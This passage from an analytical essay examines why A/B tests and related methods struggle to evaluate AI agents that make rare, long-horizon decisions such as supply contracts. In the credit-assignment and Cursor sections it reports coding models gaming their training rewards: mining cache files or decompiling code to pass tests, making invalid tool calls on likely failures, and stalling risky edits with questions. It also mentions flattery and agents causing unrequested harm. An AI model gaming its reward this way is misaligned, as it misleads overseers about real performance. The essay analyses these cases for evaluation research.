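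An owner can validate the index only by comparing its predictions with real long-run results, which Sigerson and colleagues conclude requires at least some long experiments. One or a few can be enough for a check, but learning the weights from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has signals. Hartog and colleagues propose predicting a new test's long-run effect from the effects in similar past tests, which avoids the assumption that early signals carry the whole effect. Each past experiment counts as a single observation, and they tried the method with 50 to 140 experiments.

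Suppose the manufacturer runs one such experiment anyway, with 20 contracts for each version of the agent, and three years later compares the index's prediction with what happened. With so few contracts, the measured difference between versions could easily be 15 percentage points away from the true one, so nearly any prediction would pass. Even platforms have this problem to some extent, because they run so few long experiments that their checks often lack the power to detect a failed assumption. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that long experiments also have their own pitfalls, including survivorship bias, which arises when the people who remain in a test differ from those who have left.

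A developer whose agent buys supplies for a thousand such manufacturers would see 40,000 contracts a year. That is enough to learn and check an index for ordinary purchases, though the agent will probably have changed several times before the first contracts expire. Coding agents are an even easier case, because their owners can use quick signals such as whether programmers keep the agent's edits. An owner whose agent makes few decisions could have it negotiate with simulated suppliers, but the owner would then have to trust the simulation as well as the proxy.

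### A notification every seven days

An index that has passed its checks can stop predicting the long-term outcome once people act on it. One workshop participant described a platform where engagement at 7 days had predicted engagement at 60 days in past experiments. A team can raise the 7-day number by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but people will then open the app because of the notification. In the past, they had presumably come back on day 7 because they liked the product, which is why they were still using it on day 60.

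The same thing could happen to the manufacturer without any intent to cheat. If it keeps whichever version of the agent gets the strictest penalty clauses, it may end up with one that pays for clauses no court would enforce. If it chooses by punctuality in the first three months, it will favour versions that agree to small, easy deliveries at the start. Training the agent directly on the index would make this worse, because the agent would adjust every contract to raise its score. Suppliers could also work out which months count.

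Sigerson and colleagues note that indices learned from old notification experiments go out of date as the experiments change. A platform can relearn its weights from newer tests, but the manufacturer would have to wait another three years for the contracts to run out.

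## Tracing an outcome back to the agent

When a contract ends, the manufacturer knows how it went but often not why. Late deliveries could come from the weak penalties the agent accepted, a port strike, or a buyer who forgot to send in the orders. This difficulty in identifying the cause is the last of the five obstacles in the argument that A/B testing does not carry over to agents' rare, long-horizon decisions.

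Someone looking at the late deliveries could be asking any of three questions:

- Does the new version of the agent lead to more late deliveries than the old one?
- Did the agent cause the late deliveries under this contract?
- Which step in the negotiation caused them?

An A/B test measures the difference between versions without identifying the other causes of each outcome. Random assignment keeps port strikes and forgetful buyers from systematically favouring either version. Platforms routinely run tests that work without finding out whether a particular user left because of the feed, a new job or a new baby.

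An A/B test works without tracing the cause of each failure, but tracing would make it shorter. Suppose 20% of contracts fail under the old version and 15% under the new one, and that in both groups 10 of those percentage points come from events that no agent could have prevented. The manufacturer then needs 924 contracts per variant, as before. If it could count only the failures that the agent might have prevented, it would be comparing rates of 10% and 5%, and would need 444 contracts per variant by the same formula, about half as many.

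A manufacturer that knows which version fails more often still knows little about any one contract. Suppose a very large test finds that 25% of contracts fail under a new version and 20% under the old one. The old version would then have avoided at least a fifth of the new version's failures, and possibly all of them, because it might have failed on entirely different contracts. More data would not narrow this range, and the test can't show which failures the old version would have avoided. To learn whether its agent is to blame for one disaster, the manufacturer has to investigate that case.

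### When one case affects another

Comparing versions also requires that the version used in one case not affect the others, an issue Narayanan touched on in the complaint about feeds. Statisticians call this requirement the stable unit treatment value assumption. Agents can violate it by sharing a memory, bidding in the same market or dealing with the same supplier.

A/B tests assume that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group, and recommendation algorithms already violate this assumption when they learn from each other's data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and Peng, 2023) names the resulting error "symbiosis bias" and reports finding it in a large test on a global recommender system. The new algorithm recommended recently published content more often, and its users consumed more of it. The control group also consumed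 more of it, although its algorithm hadn't been changed, because that algorithm was training on data from the other group's users. The experiment assigned whole countries to each version, so friends influencing one another probably don't explain the result.

A biased estimate can still identify the better algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows when this happens for simple algorithms that must choose between trying unfamiliar options and sticking with what has worked. If the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, the test still favours the better one on average. If it experiments too little, sharing data reverses the result. The true gap grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the measured gap has the wrong sign and grows only with the logarithm of that number.

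This could easily happen to a purchasing agent. Suppose the old version always returns to suppliers that have done well, while the new one also tries unfamiliar firms, some of which turn out to be bad. If both versions read the same notes on suppliers, the old one can use every good firm the new one finds and avoid the bad ones, so it may well win the test. Once the manufacturer retires the new version, the agent stops finding new suppliers.

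Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits how companies already launch changes. The company gradually gives the apparent winner more of the traffic and watches overall performance. If overall performance gets worse as that version's share grows, the test probably picked the wrong one. The manufacturer has far too few contracts to see such a trend.

Shared memory can also make a test result disappear after launch. The tianpan.co blog post *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* describes an agent whose two variants store notes about each user in the same place. During the test, each variant reads notes that the other wrote. After launch, the winning variant reads only its own notes, a situation the test did not cover. The post recommends giving each variant a separate memory and logging how often one reads what the other wrote.

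*Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of such carry-over. On the dataset whose questions most often involved the same people and things, scores rose steadily with the order of the runs in all six groups. This would happen by chance about six times in 10,000. Earlier runs probably left behind information that helped later ones. The paper also describes more ordinary mistakes. In one set of comparisons, the version with memory always ran first, and the servers became about 3.5 times slower over several days, so the comparisons could not separate the effect of memory from that of timing.

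One case can affect another through the market even when the agents share nothing. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, in which people influence their contacts, from competitive ones, in which helping one participant affects its rivals. Suppose a foundry needs to average $100,000 per contract to stay in business. The manufacturer's new agent negotiates a price of $95,000, and the foundry makes up the loss by charging the old agent $105,000. The test shows a saving of $10,000 per contract. If the manufacturer then uses the new agent for every contract, the foundry can no longer make up the loss on other contracts, so its price returns to $100,000 and the saving is zero.

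The usual remedy is to keep the groups apart, for example by letting one version handle all contracts with a given supplier. But the test then has only as many independent cases as there are suppliers, and the electronic controllers have only two, which compete with each other. Keeping separate memories also means that each version learns from half as much experience. Brennan and colleagues simulated three ways of separating groups and found that each reduced the bias but created new problems, such as less training data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes letting the algorithms share data but weighting each data point by how likely it was to come from one group or the other. This works for a model that the company trains during the test, but it wouldn't stop the foundry from raising its prices.

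Another option is to use the old version for everyone in some months and the new version in others. This keeps the two versions from competing at the same time, but Li and colleagues point out that a customer may see a product under one algorithm and buy it under the next. Likewise, a supplier angered by a negotiation in March may still be angry in April.

### Agents that change before the results arrive

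A test also needs a version that stays the same long enough to be worth judging. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the open problems of long experiments on platforms. In many of these experiments, the company keeps giving one group new features while withholding them from the other, so the difference between the groups measures the whole series of changes. Even if engineers add nothing, an algorithm that trains on new data can gradually become a different one.

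The industry paper's suggestion is to describe a user's outcome as a function of every version the user has had. In symbols, the outcome for user $i$ at time $t$ is

$$Y_{i,t}(Z_1, Z_2, \dots, Z_t),$$

where $Z_1$ is the version in use in the first period, $Z_2$ the version in the second, and so on. This makes it clear what an experiment compares, but leaves the practical difficulty. Sigerson and colleagues say it remains open how to isolate the long-term effect of a single refinement, or how to identify refinements that matter only in combination.

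Suppose the developer updates the manufacturer's agent every two months, or 18 times during a three-year contract. If the agent only negotiates, each contract's outcome can still be traced to the version that signed it, and the test gives a valid result for that version. But by the time the manufacturer gets the result, that version is 18 updates out of date. The result's usefulness depends on how much the current version has in common with the earlier one, which the test can't establish.

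If the agent also places orders and handles complaints, every update can affect contracts that are already running. Each of the 18 updates may or may not have been worthwhile, which gives 262,144 possible combinations. If the developer still offered the original agent, the manufacturer could keep some contracts on it for three years as a holdout. Comparing these with the other contracts could show whether the updates were worthwhile overall, but not which one to undo.

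### People who correct the agent

Careful owners have people check what an agent does, so the test measures only the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose the old version makes a serious mistake in 10% of contracts and the new one in 20%, and reviewers catch nine mistakes out of ten. Serious mistakes then remain in 1% and 2% of the signed contracts. To detect the difference, the sample-size formula gives 204 contracts per variant without reviewers and nearly 2,400 with them.

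The test still accurately measures how the agent and reviewers perform together, which is often what an owner wants to know. It becomes misleading if the owner sees two low error rates, concludes that both versions are safe, and removes the reviewers. An owner who wants to know about the agent alone can score its drafts before anyone corrects them, though this again means relying on an early signal.

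Overrides can also undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose managers distrust the new version and take over its hardest negotiations. If the analyst then leaves those contracts out, the new version is judged only on the easier ones and looks better than it is. The analyst should count each contract under the version it was randomly assigned to, even if a manager finished the negotiation. The result may then partly reflect how well the managers negotiate, but the groups remain comparable.

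### Old records in place of new tests

Since new tests are so slow, the manufacturer might prefer to use the records it already has. Suppose it has full transcripts of the old version's 120 completed negotiations and the outcome of each contract. Estimating from these how well the new version would have done is called off-policy evaluation, where a policy is an agent's way of choosing actions.

The standard method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to the records in which the old agent happened to act as the new one would. For a negotiation of $T$ steps, the weight is

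$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the new agent would take action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$, and the denominator is the same probability for the old agent. The supplier's replies cancel out because the supplier would respond the same way to a given message whichever agent sent it. If the old agent has some chance of taking every action the new one might take, the weighted average of the outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the new agent's average outcome, so the method seems to give the result of an A/B test without running one.

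Because the ratios multiply, the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) later proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of this basic method always grows exponentially once the horizon is long enough.

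The two agents don't have to be very different for this to happen. Suppose that at every step the old agent chooses between two options with equal probability, while the new one picks the first about 66% of the time. The second moment of the ratio (the average of its square) is then about 1.1. Over $T$ steps it becomes $1.1^T$, which is about 117 after 50 steps and 190 million after 200.

Dividing the number of records by this factor gives roughly the number of direct observations of the new agent they are equivalent to. The manufacturer's 120 negotiations, at 50 steps each, are equivalent to about one direct observation. A million records of 200 steps each are equivalent to less than a hundredth of one.

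In the 200-step case, a typical record gets a weight of about 1/38,000, although the average weight is exactly 1. The average is that high only because extremely rare records have enormous weights, and the owner's files almost certainly don't contain any of them. The estimate will therefore usually be far too low, but it will be far too high if one of those rare records does turn up.

Liu, Tang and colleagues avoid the curse by weighting individual situations instead of whole histories, but their method needs an extra assumption. In their example, positions are arranged in a circle, and an old policy mostly moves clockwise while a new one mostly moves anticlockwise. Their paths look completely different, but in the long run both policies visit every position equally often. An analyst who only needs to know how often each policy reaches each position can correct for a single step, however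 long the path.

This works if the process is Markov, meaning that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. The old policy must also have visited the states that the new one would reach. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that when the process is Markov, the lowest achievable error variance generally grows only polynomially with the horizon, roughly as $T^2$ under the paper's conditions. If the process isn't assumed to be Markov, exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that doesn't make some other assumption.

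An analyst can make any process Markov by defining the state as the entire history, but Kallus and Uehara note that this brings back the curse of horizon. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already derived a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate in that case, and the bound contains the same squared products of ratios.

Unfortunately, the natural state for an agent built on a language model is the entire history, since the agent typically reads the transcript so far before each action. The manufacturer could use a shorter description, such as the current price offer and the days left before the deadline, but that assumes nothing else matters. The assumption would be wrong if the supplier were still annoyed about something the agent wrote in the first week.

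Even a good description doesn't help if the old agent never did what the new one does. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) calls this deficient support. If the old version never offered a higher price in return for stiffer penalties, no reweighting of its records can show how suppliers would respond to that offer. The versions an owner most needs to evaluate are often those that do something the old version never did.

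*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on four benchmarks, including simulated shopping and household tasks. The importance ratios for whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Basic importance sampling ranked the agents worse than chance, with an average correlation of −0.61 between its ranking and the true one.

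Their alternative is a world model, which learns from the logs how the environment responds to actions. The new agent then acts inside this model. The resulting rankings of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true ones. But most rankings compared versions of a single agent with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. Two competent versions of a purchasing agent would be much harder to tell apart. The experiments also checked only the accuracy of the rankings, not of the predicted scores. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest using the world model to shortlist agents and then testing the closest candidates live, which seems sensible if the owner can run live tests.

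*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs to evaluate a health-coaching chatbot one turn at a time and caps every ratio at 50. This cautious approach keeps the variance manageable but leaves out how one piece of advice affects later turns, and the paper does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

### Which step was it?

An agent trained with reinforcement learning may take hundreds of actions and receive a single score at the end. Its developers need a way to determine how much each action contributed to that score, which is called the credit assignment problem.

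A common training method runs the agent on the same task several times, compares the scores, and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. A blunder in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the other actions in it. Over enough attempts, this mistaken reinforcement averages out, because blunders occur more often in attempts that fail. Training can therefore work without tracing causes, for much the same reason that an A/B test can, but it needs a great many attempts.

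Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, describes the difficulty in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a coding model released in May 2026. Training runs can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" error and continues. One such error among hundreds of valid tool calls hardly changes the final score, so the score does little to discourage it.

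Cursor's solution is to put feedback at the step where the mistake happened:

1. Find the faulty turn and write a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available.
2. Insert the hint just before that turn and calculate what the model would now be likely to do. The wrong tool becomes less probable and a valid one more probable.
3. Train the model, *without* the hint, to move towards those probabilities on that turn only.

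The rest of the run still counts towards the overall score. Cursor used the method for tool errors, coding style and communication.

The same account shows that a good final score doesn't guarantee good steps. In some training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program, asked the model to rebuild it, and scored the result with the program's tests. In one case, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor discovered these workarounds with monitoring tools that examined the model's actions.

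Other researchers try to estimate the credit for each step automatically. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the language model judge its own steps after a run ends. This improved success rates by 7.7% on a simulated shopping benchmark and by 13.8% on a household-task benchmark, compared with a standard method that relies on final scores. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) instead uses the environment's responses to the agent during the run.

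Estimates for single steps can be very noisy, because the final score also depends on everything that happens afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a step's estimate a lot of weight when the choice of action at that step explains most of the variation in final scores, and falls back on the score for the whole run when later events explain most of it. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines step-level and whole-run credit, but sets their weights according to how improbable the model's own response was.

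These methods make better use of a score once it is available. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) observes that earlier work on step-level credit mainly improves how external rewards are redistributed across a run. For a supply contract, there is no reward to redistribute until the three years are over. By then, strikes, bankruptcies and late orders will have affected the result far more than most sentences in the negotiation did. By *AdaStep*'s reasoning, the step-level estimates should then be given very little weight.

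Cursor can give its hints before the outcome is known, because someone or something can recognise the mistake when it happens. Calling a missing tool produces an error message at once. A lawyer could mark a bad clause in the controller contract just as quickly. The developer could then train the agent on the correction if it had a record of the whole negotiation and not just tool calls it couldn't link together. But the agent would learn the lawyer's opinion of the clause, which may be wrong.

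## How often, how fast and how reversibly agents act today

The pump manufacturer is hypothetical, but the argument that owners lose control includes the claim that real agents make few important decisions and that the results come late. Companies that run agents have published enough data on what their agents do to check part of this claim.

### A million tool calls

The broadest sample comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Thousands of companies build agents on Anthropic's Claude models through its API, the interface their software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command, looking up a record or sending a message. The researchers could not read the calls because of privacy constraints, so they had Claude classify each one from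 its context.

By Claude's count, only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field had more than a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates this in its headline, since more than half of the calls were outside software.

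Anthropic could measure how long turns last in Claude Code, its coding agent, because it can follow sessions there from start to finish. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

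The argument is about important decisions, and counting tool calls is a poor way to measure how often agents make them. Counted by tool calls, most of what agents do looks rather like ranking posts, because the actions are frequent and quick, and somebody can usually undo them.

### Many calls, few decisions

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes how an engineer used Claude Code to diagnose and fix eight database failures at one company over ten days. The agent made about 3,000 tool calls in 27 sessions, or roughly 375 calls per failure. If the engineer had wanted to compare two versions of the agent by whether they fixed each failure, which was the outcome that mattered, the sample would have been eight.

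The 0.8% is a share of calls, and a single task can take hundreds of calls. At that rate, a task of 375 calls would contain three irreversible actions on average. Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes 500 calls per contract as it researches suppliers, drafts terms and negotiates. Its 40 signatures a year are then 0.2% of its 20,000 calls. By this measure the agent looks four times as safe as the average in Anthropic's sample, even though every task ends in a three-year commitment.

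Anthropic acknowledges that it judged each API call separately and can't reliably link calls into sessions, so it can't see the combined effect of a series of harmless steps. It also acknowledges that sampling by call gives extra weight to deployments that make many calls, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit the same files, and that it often can't tell whether an action was real. For example, some agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency, but the trades may have been simulated.

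The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none. The share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks aren't always high-stakes, but if the two tend to go together, people were involved less often in high-stakes tasks.

### After February 2026

Anthropic's sample ends in early 2026. Newer figures, mostly about Claude Code, suggest that people have become less involved. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since 14 August, an automated check that blocks risky actions has replaced the prompts by default in new sessions on most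 individual and team plans.

Users were much more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A coding session can produce dozens of permission prompts but only a few plans, so people may have more patience for reviewing plans.

A human in the loop may also have less influence than the phrase implies. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned the option the agent would favour, and the analysts accepted it 86% of the time. A log of this work would show the analysts making decisions that the agent had largely settled.

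Agents also produce more output than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Newer data include some consequential actions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those with the automated check. Flagged sessions are unusual, so the rate for ordinary work must be far lower. Inside Anthropic, the check once stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about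 two thousand machines' worth of running software and deleting training jobs using hundreds of chips.

Outside software, some companies keep agents away from important transactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. High-stakes actions are therefore rare in today's data partly because other businesses don't allow them, which could change quickly.

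### Cursor's two products

Two of Cursor's coding tools show how a developer's control changes as decisions become less frequent. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one keystroke or ignore. Tab is closer to a feed than to an agent, and it handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

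Cursor trains Tab directly on these reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying quiet unless $p$ is above 25%. If Cursor wants fewer interruptions, it can raise the threshold by changing the two numbers. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, which means that Cursor has to release each version to users before it can make the next one. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

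The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

Composer, the second product, is an agent that carries out programming tasks over many steps. Its users typically respond within an hour of a proposed edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe its training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, checks it on fixed tests and releases it. It can repeat this cycle as often as every five hours. In an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

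Cursor can easily detect an effect of that size. If users kept 80% of edits before and the gain is relative, the sample-size formula gives about 7,400 edits per version. A customer with ten programmers, each judging 30 edits a day, would need about ten weeks to run the same test, and somewhat longer in practice because edits by the same programmer resemble each other.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor then counted invalid calls as failures. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions instead. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that Composer was editing less and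 less.

A purchasing agent could similarly learn to let difficult negotiations lapse if the manufacturer scored only signed contracts, because doing so might raise its average. Cursor could spot the problem in a trend across a huge number of interactions, but the manufacturer might only see lapsed negotiations rise from two a year to four, which could easily be chance.

Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about such exploits, because users who are trying to get work done will object, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. This argument is persuasive for broken tool calls, but less persuasive when users like the exploit, as many at first liked GPT-4o's flattery.

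### Fewer but clearer verdicts

Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues write that feedback will become "less frequent but also crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

Suppose a programmer used to judge 20 edits in an afternoon and now judges one finished feature. By the sample-size formula, one judgment is as informative as 20 independent ones if the difference between versions is $\sqrt{20}$ (about 4.5) times as large relative to the noise. In practice the difference needn't be that large, because edits to the same feature are far from independent.

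Judging a whole task can also reveal things that judging each step can't. A programmer might keep 20 edits that each look sensible and then find that the feature doesn't work. The share of edits that users kept wouldn't show this, however many edits Cursor logged. So Cursor is probably right about tasks whose results users can judge when they come back, even though a single judgment gives less guidance on which step to correct.

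However, the outcome of a task isn't always known when the agent finishes it. When the agent hands over the signed controller contract, the purchasing manager can judge the document, but the supplier hasn't delivered anything yet. Unless the manufacturer waits three years, the feedback on that task is less frequent without being any clearer. Even a feature that works today may turn out to be very hard to maintain.

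| What someone judges | When they can judge it | How soon a new version can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestion from Tab | Within moments | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| An edit by Composer | Within an hour | About 5 hours |
| A long programming task | After several hours | Cursor is still adapting its training |
| A supply contract | After three years | Any time, but without knowing how the contract turned out |

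### A/B tests for sale

Companies that deploy agents no longer have to build their own testing software. Amazon's documentation for AgentCore, its service for running agents, describes an A/B test that splits live traffic between two versions of an agent. The versions can differ by anything from a few words of instructions to the entire program. Software chosen by the customer scores each session when it ends, and the service reports each version's average score, with a confidence interval and a p-value. Looking at results early is a common mistake in A/B testing, but Amazon says its customers can look at any time without invalidating the statistics.

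Amazon's A/B testing tool treats each session as one case, which works only if someone can score the session when it ends. That is reasonable for a customer-service agent answering a question about a refund, but a manufacturer's supply negotiation may run for weeks over many sessions. The tool assigns versions of the agent by session ID, so unless the manufacturer keeps the same ID throughout, the version might change partway through the negotiation.

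Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, now offers something similar. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a feature that lets engineers compare versions of an agent on real traffic instead of relying only on prepared test questions. An example screen from Datadog compares 45 experiments by answer accuracy, hallucination rate, duration and errors, all available soon after the agent finishes. Datadog's general A/B testing product also accepts business metrics that customers define, including slower ones, but software cannot shorten the wait for outcomes that take years to appear.

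Datadog has an agent, Bits, that investigates faults in computer systems. The company tried testing it by rerunning live investigations, but reports that this "did not scale". The systems under investigation kept changing, and nobody could replay a case once its data had expired. Datadog instead built an offline system for replaying realistic faults.

Some vendors also sell agents for work that is both frequent and important. OpenAI, for example, offers a platform called Presence for "high-volume, high-stakes workflows". The owner of such an agent would have plenty of cases for an A/B test, but would have to decide whether it is acceptable to give half of them to a version that might be worse.

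### Rare for the user, common for the developer

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can sell a car, book travel or get a bill reduced, according to *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* (Revell, 2026). Most people sell a car only a few times in their lives. Over 10 million people had used Muse by late October, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

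Suppose ten million people each sell a car once in ten years and leave the sale to Muse. Meta would see a million sales a year, or about 2,700 a day. If the differences between sale prices and independent valuations have a standard deviation of 15%, a test that can detect a 1% improvement needs 3,600 sales per version, and Meta could finish it in under three days. Each user sells only one car in those ten years, so they can't tell whether another version would have got a higher price.

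A decision that a deployer rarely faces can therefore be routine for the developer. This seriously weakens the claim that agents' decisions are too few for A/B testing, because copies of one agent can serve millions of people and the developer can pool their results, whereas a human car dealer can't pool results with every other dealer in the country. Spreading the test across many sellers also lowers the stakes, since a slightly low price hurts one seller only a little and Meta can withdraw the worse version within the week.

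The advantage is smaller when outcomes are slow or the developer can't observe them. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse can also take on long-term goals such as setting up a new business. Meta might see thousands of new businesses a year, but it would have to wait several years to learn which ones survive, and it would need the owners to report the outcomes.

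A company that supplies only the underlying model may see even less. Anthropic handles requests from thousands of customers' agents but can't reliably group those requests into tasks, let alone learn how a contract ended. A model developer could therefore have 40,000 supply contracts in its traffic and no outcomes to compare. To collect the outcomes, it would need a thousand manufacturers to report their late deliveries and disputes, which many would consider confidential.

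| Decision | What one deployer can test | What the developer can test |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to code | A small gain, in a few months | The same gain, very quickly |
| The sale of a used car | Nothing | A 1% difference in price, within days |
| The launch of a small business | Nothing | Early signs soon, survival only after years |
| A contract for a part that two firms make | Nothing | Almost nothing |

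### Whose average is it?

When only the developer can run the test, the developer also chooses the metric. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reports that Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do.

Half of the people who ask one version of Muse about washing machines might buy one, for $600 on average. With another version, 55% might buy one, for $620. If the fee is a percentage of the price, Meta would earn about 14% more from the second version. Whether that version is better for users depends on why they bought. It may have found machines they liked more, or persuaded them not to wait for a sale.

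There is no public evidence that Meta chooses between versions of Muse this way, and it has a good reason not to, since people who feel cheated by an agent can stop using it. But they have to notice that they were cheated, and someone who overpays by 3% for a washing machine probably won't, just as people using a feed don't notice how much weight its ranking gives to comments.

OpenAI's incentives are different for now. Its personal agents, called Dots, can also shop, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they became available on a cheaper subscription on 2 December. Constantin reports that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases at present, and that users of its payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, must approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents buy things without asking, within limits the users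 set. The approvals give users a veto, but they could also give OpenAI a convenient metric, the share of proposed purchases that users approve, which would have the same weakness as a thumbs-up.

Even a developer with no interest of its own can choose a version that is wrong for a particular customer. Suppose a purchasing agent serves a thousand manufacturers, and a new version gets lower prices by accepting weaker penalties for late delivery. It saves each of the 900 companies that keep large stocks $2,000 a year, but costs each of the other 100, including the pump manufacturer, $10,000 a year in stopped production. The developer launches it because the average gain is $800.

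The developer could let customers keep the old version or tell the agent how much they care about punctuality. It could also run separate tests on groups of similar customers. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work. But a group that matches the manufacturer perfectly has only 40 contracts a year.

### Rare for both

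For some decisions, a developer that pools data across copies of an agent has hardly any more relevant cases than the deployer has. The contract for electronic controllers is one example, because only two firms make them and few of the developer's other customers will ever negotiate with either. Advising a company on buying its largest competitor is similar. The developer may have seen hundreds of acquisitions, but this one may depend on a regulator's attitude to a market with three firms.

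Some failures are rare for both developers and their customers, even when the decisions that lead to them are routine. Coding agents delete files every day but rarely destroy a company's live database. A developer with a million customers will see such a disaster sooner than any single customer does, and it can learn from the first one by reading the log. But it would need to see many more of them to measure whether an update has made them even rarer.

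Running many copies of an agent can also make the sample look larger than it is when they all face the same event. Suppose that at the start of a shortage of electronic parts, purchasing agents at a thousand manufacturers decide in the same week whether to order early. The developer has a thousand decisions to study, all from one shortage. A version that ordered early may have done well because this shortage was long, and the next one could be short. If every agent orders early, their orders will make the shortage worse, and the developer wouldn't see this effect in a test where only half of them did so.

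Nobody knows how many rare, long-horizon decisions agents already make. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each tool call, then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. To protect customers' privacy, its system excluded any cluster with too few calls or customers, so a task that only a handful of companies give to Claude doesn't appear in the analysis, however high the stakes.

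## What owners can use when A/B tests fail

The manufacturer signs a contract for electronic controllers once every three years, so it will never have enough contracts for an A/B test. But before the real talks begin, it could have each version of its agent negotiate the contract a thousand times with a simulated supplier.

### Practice negotiations

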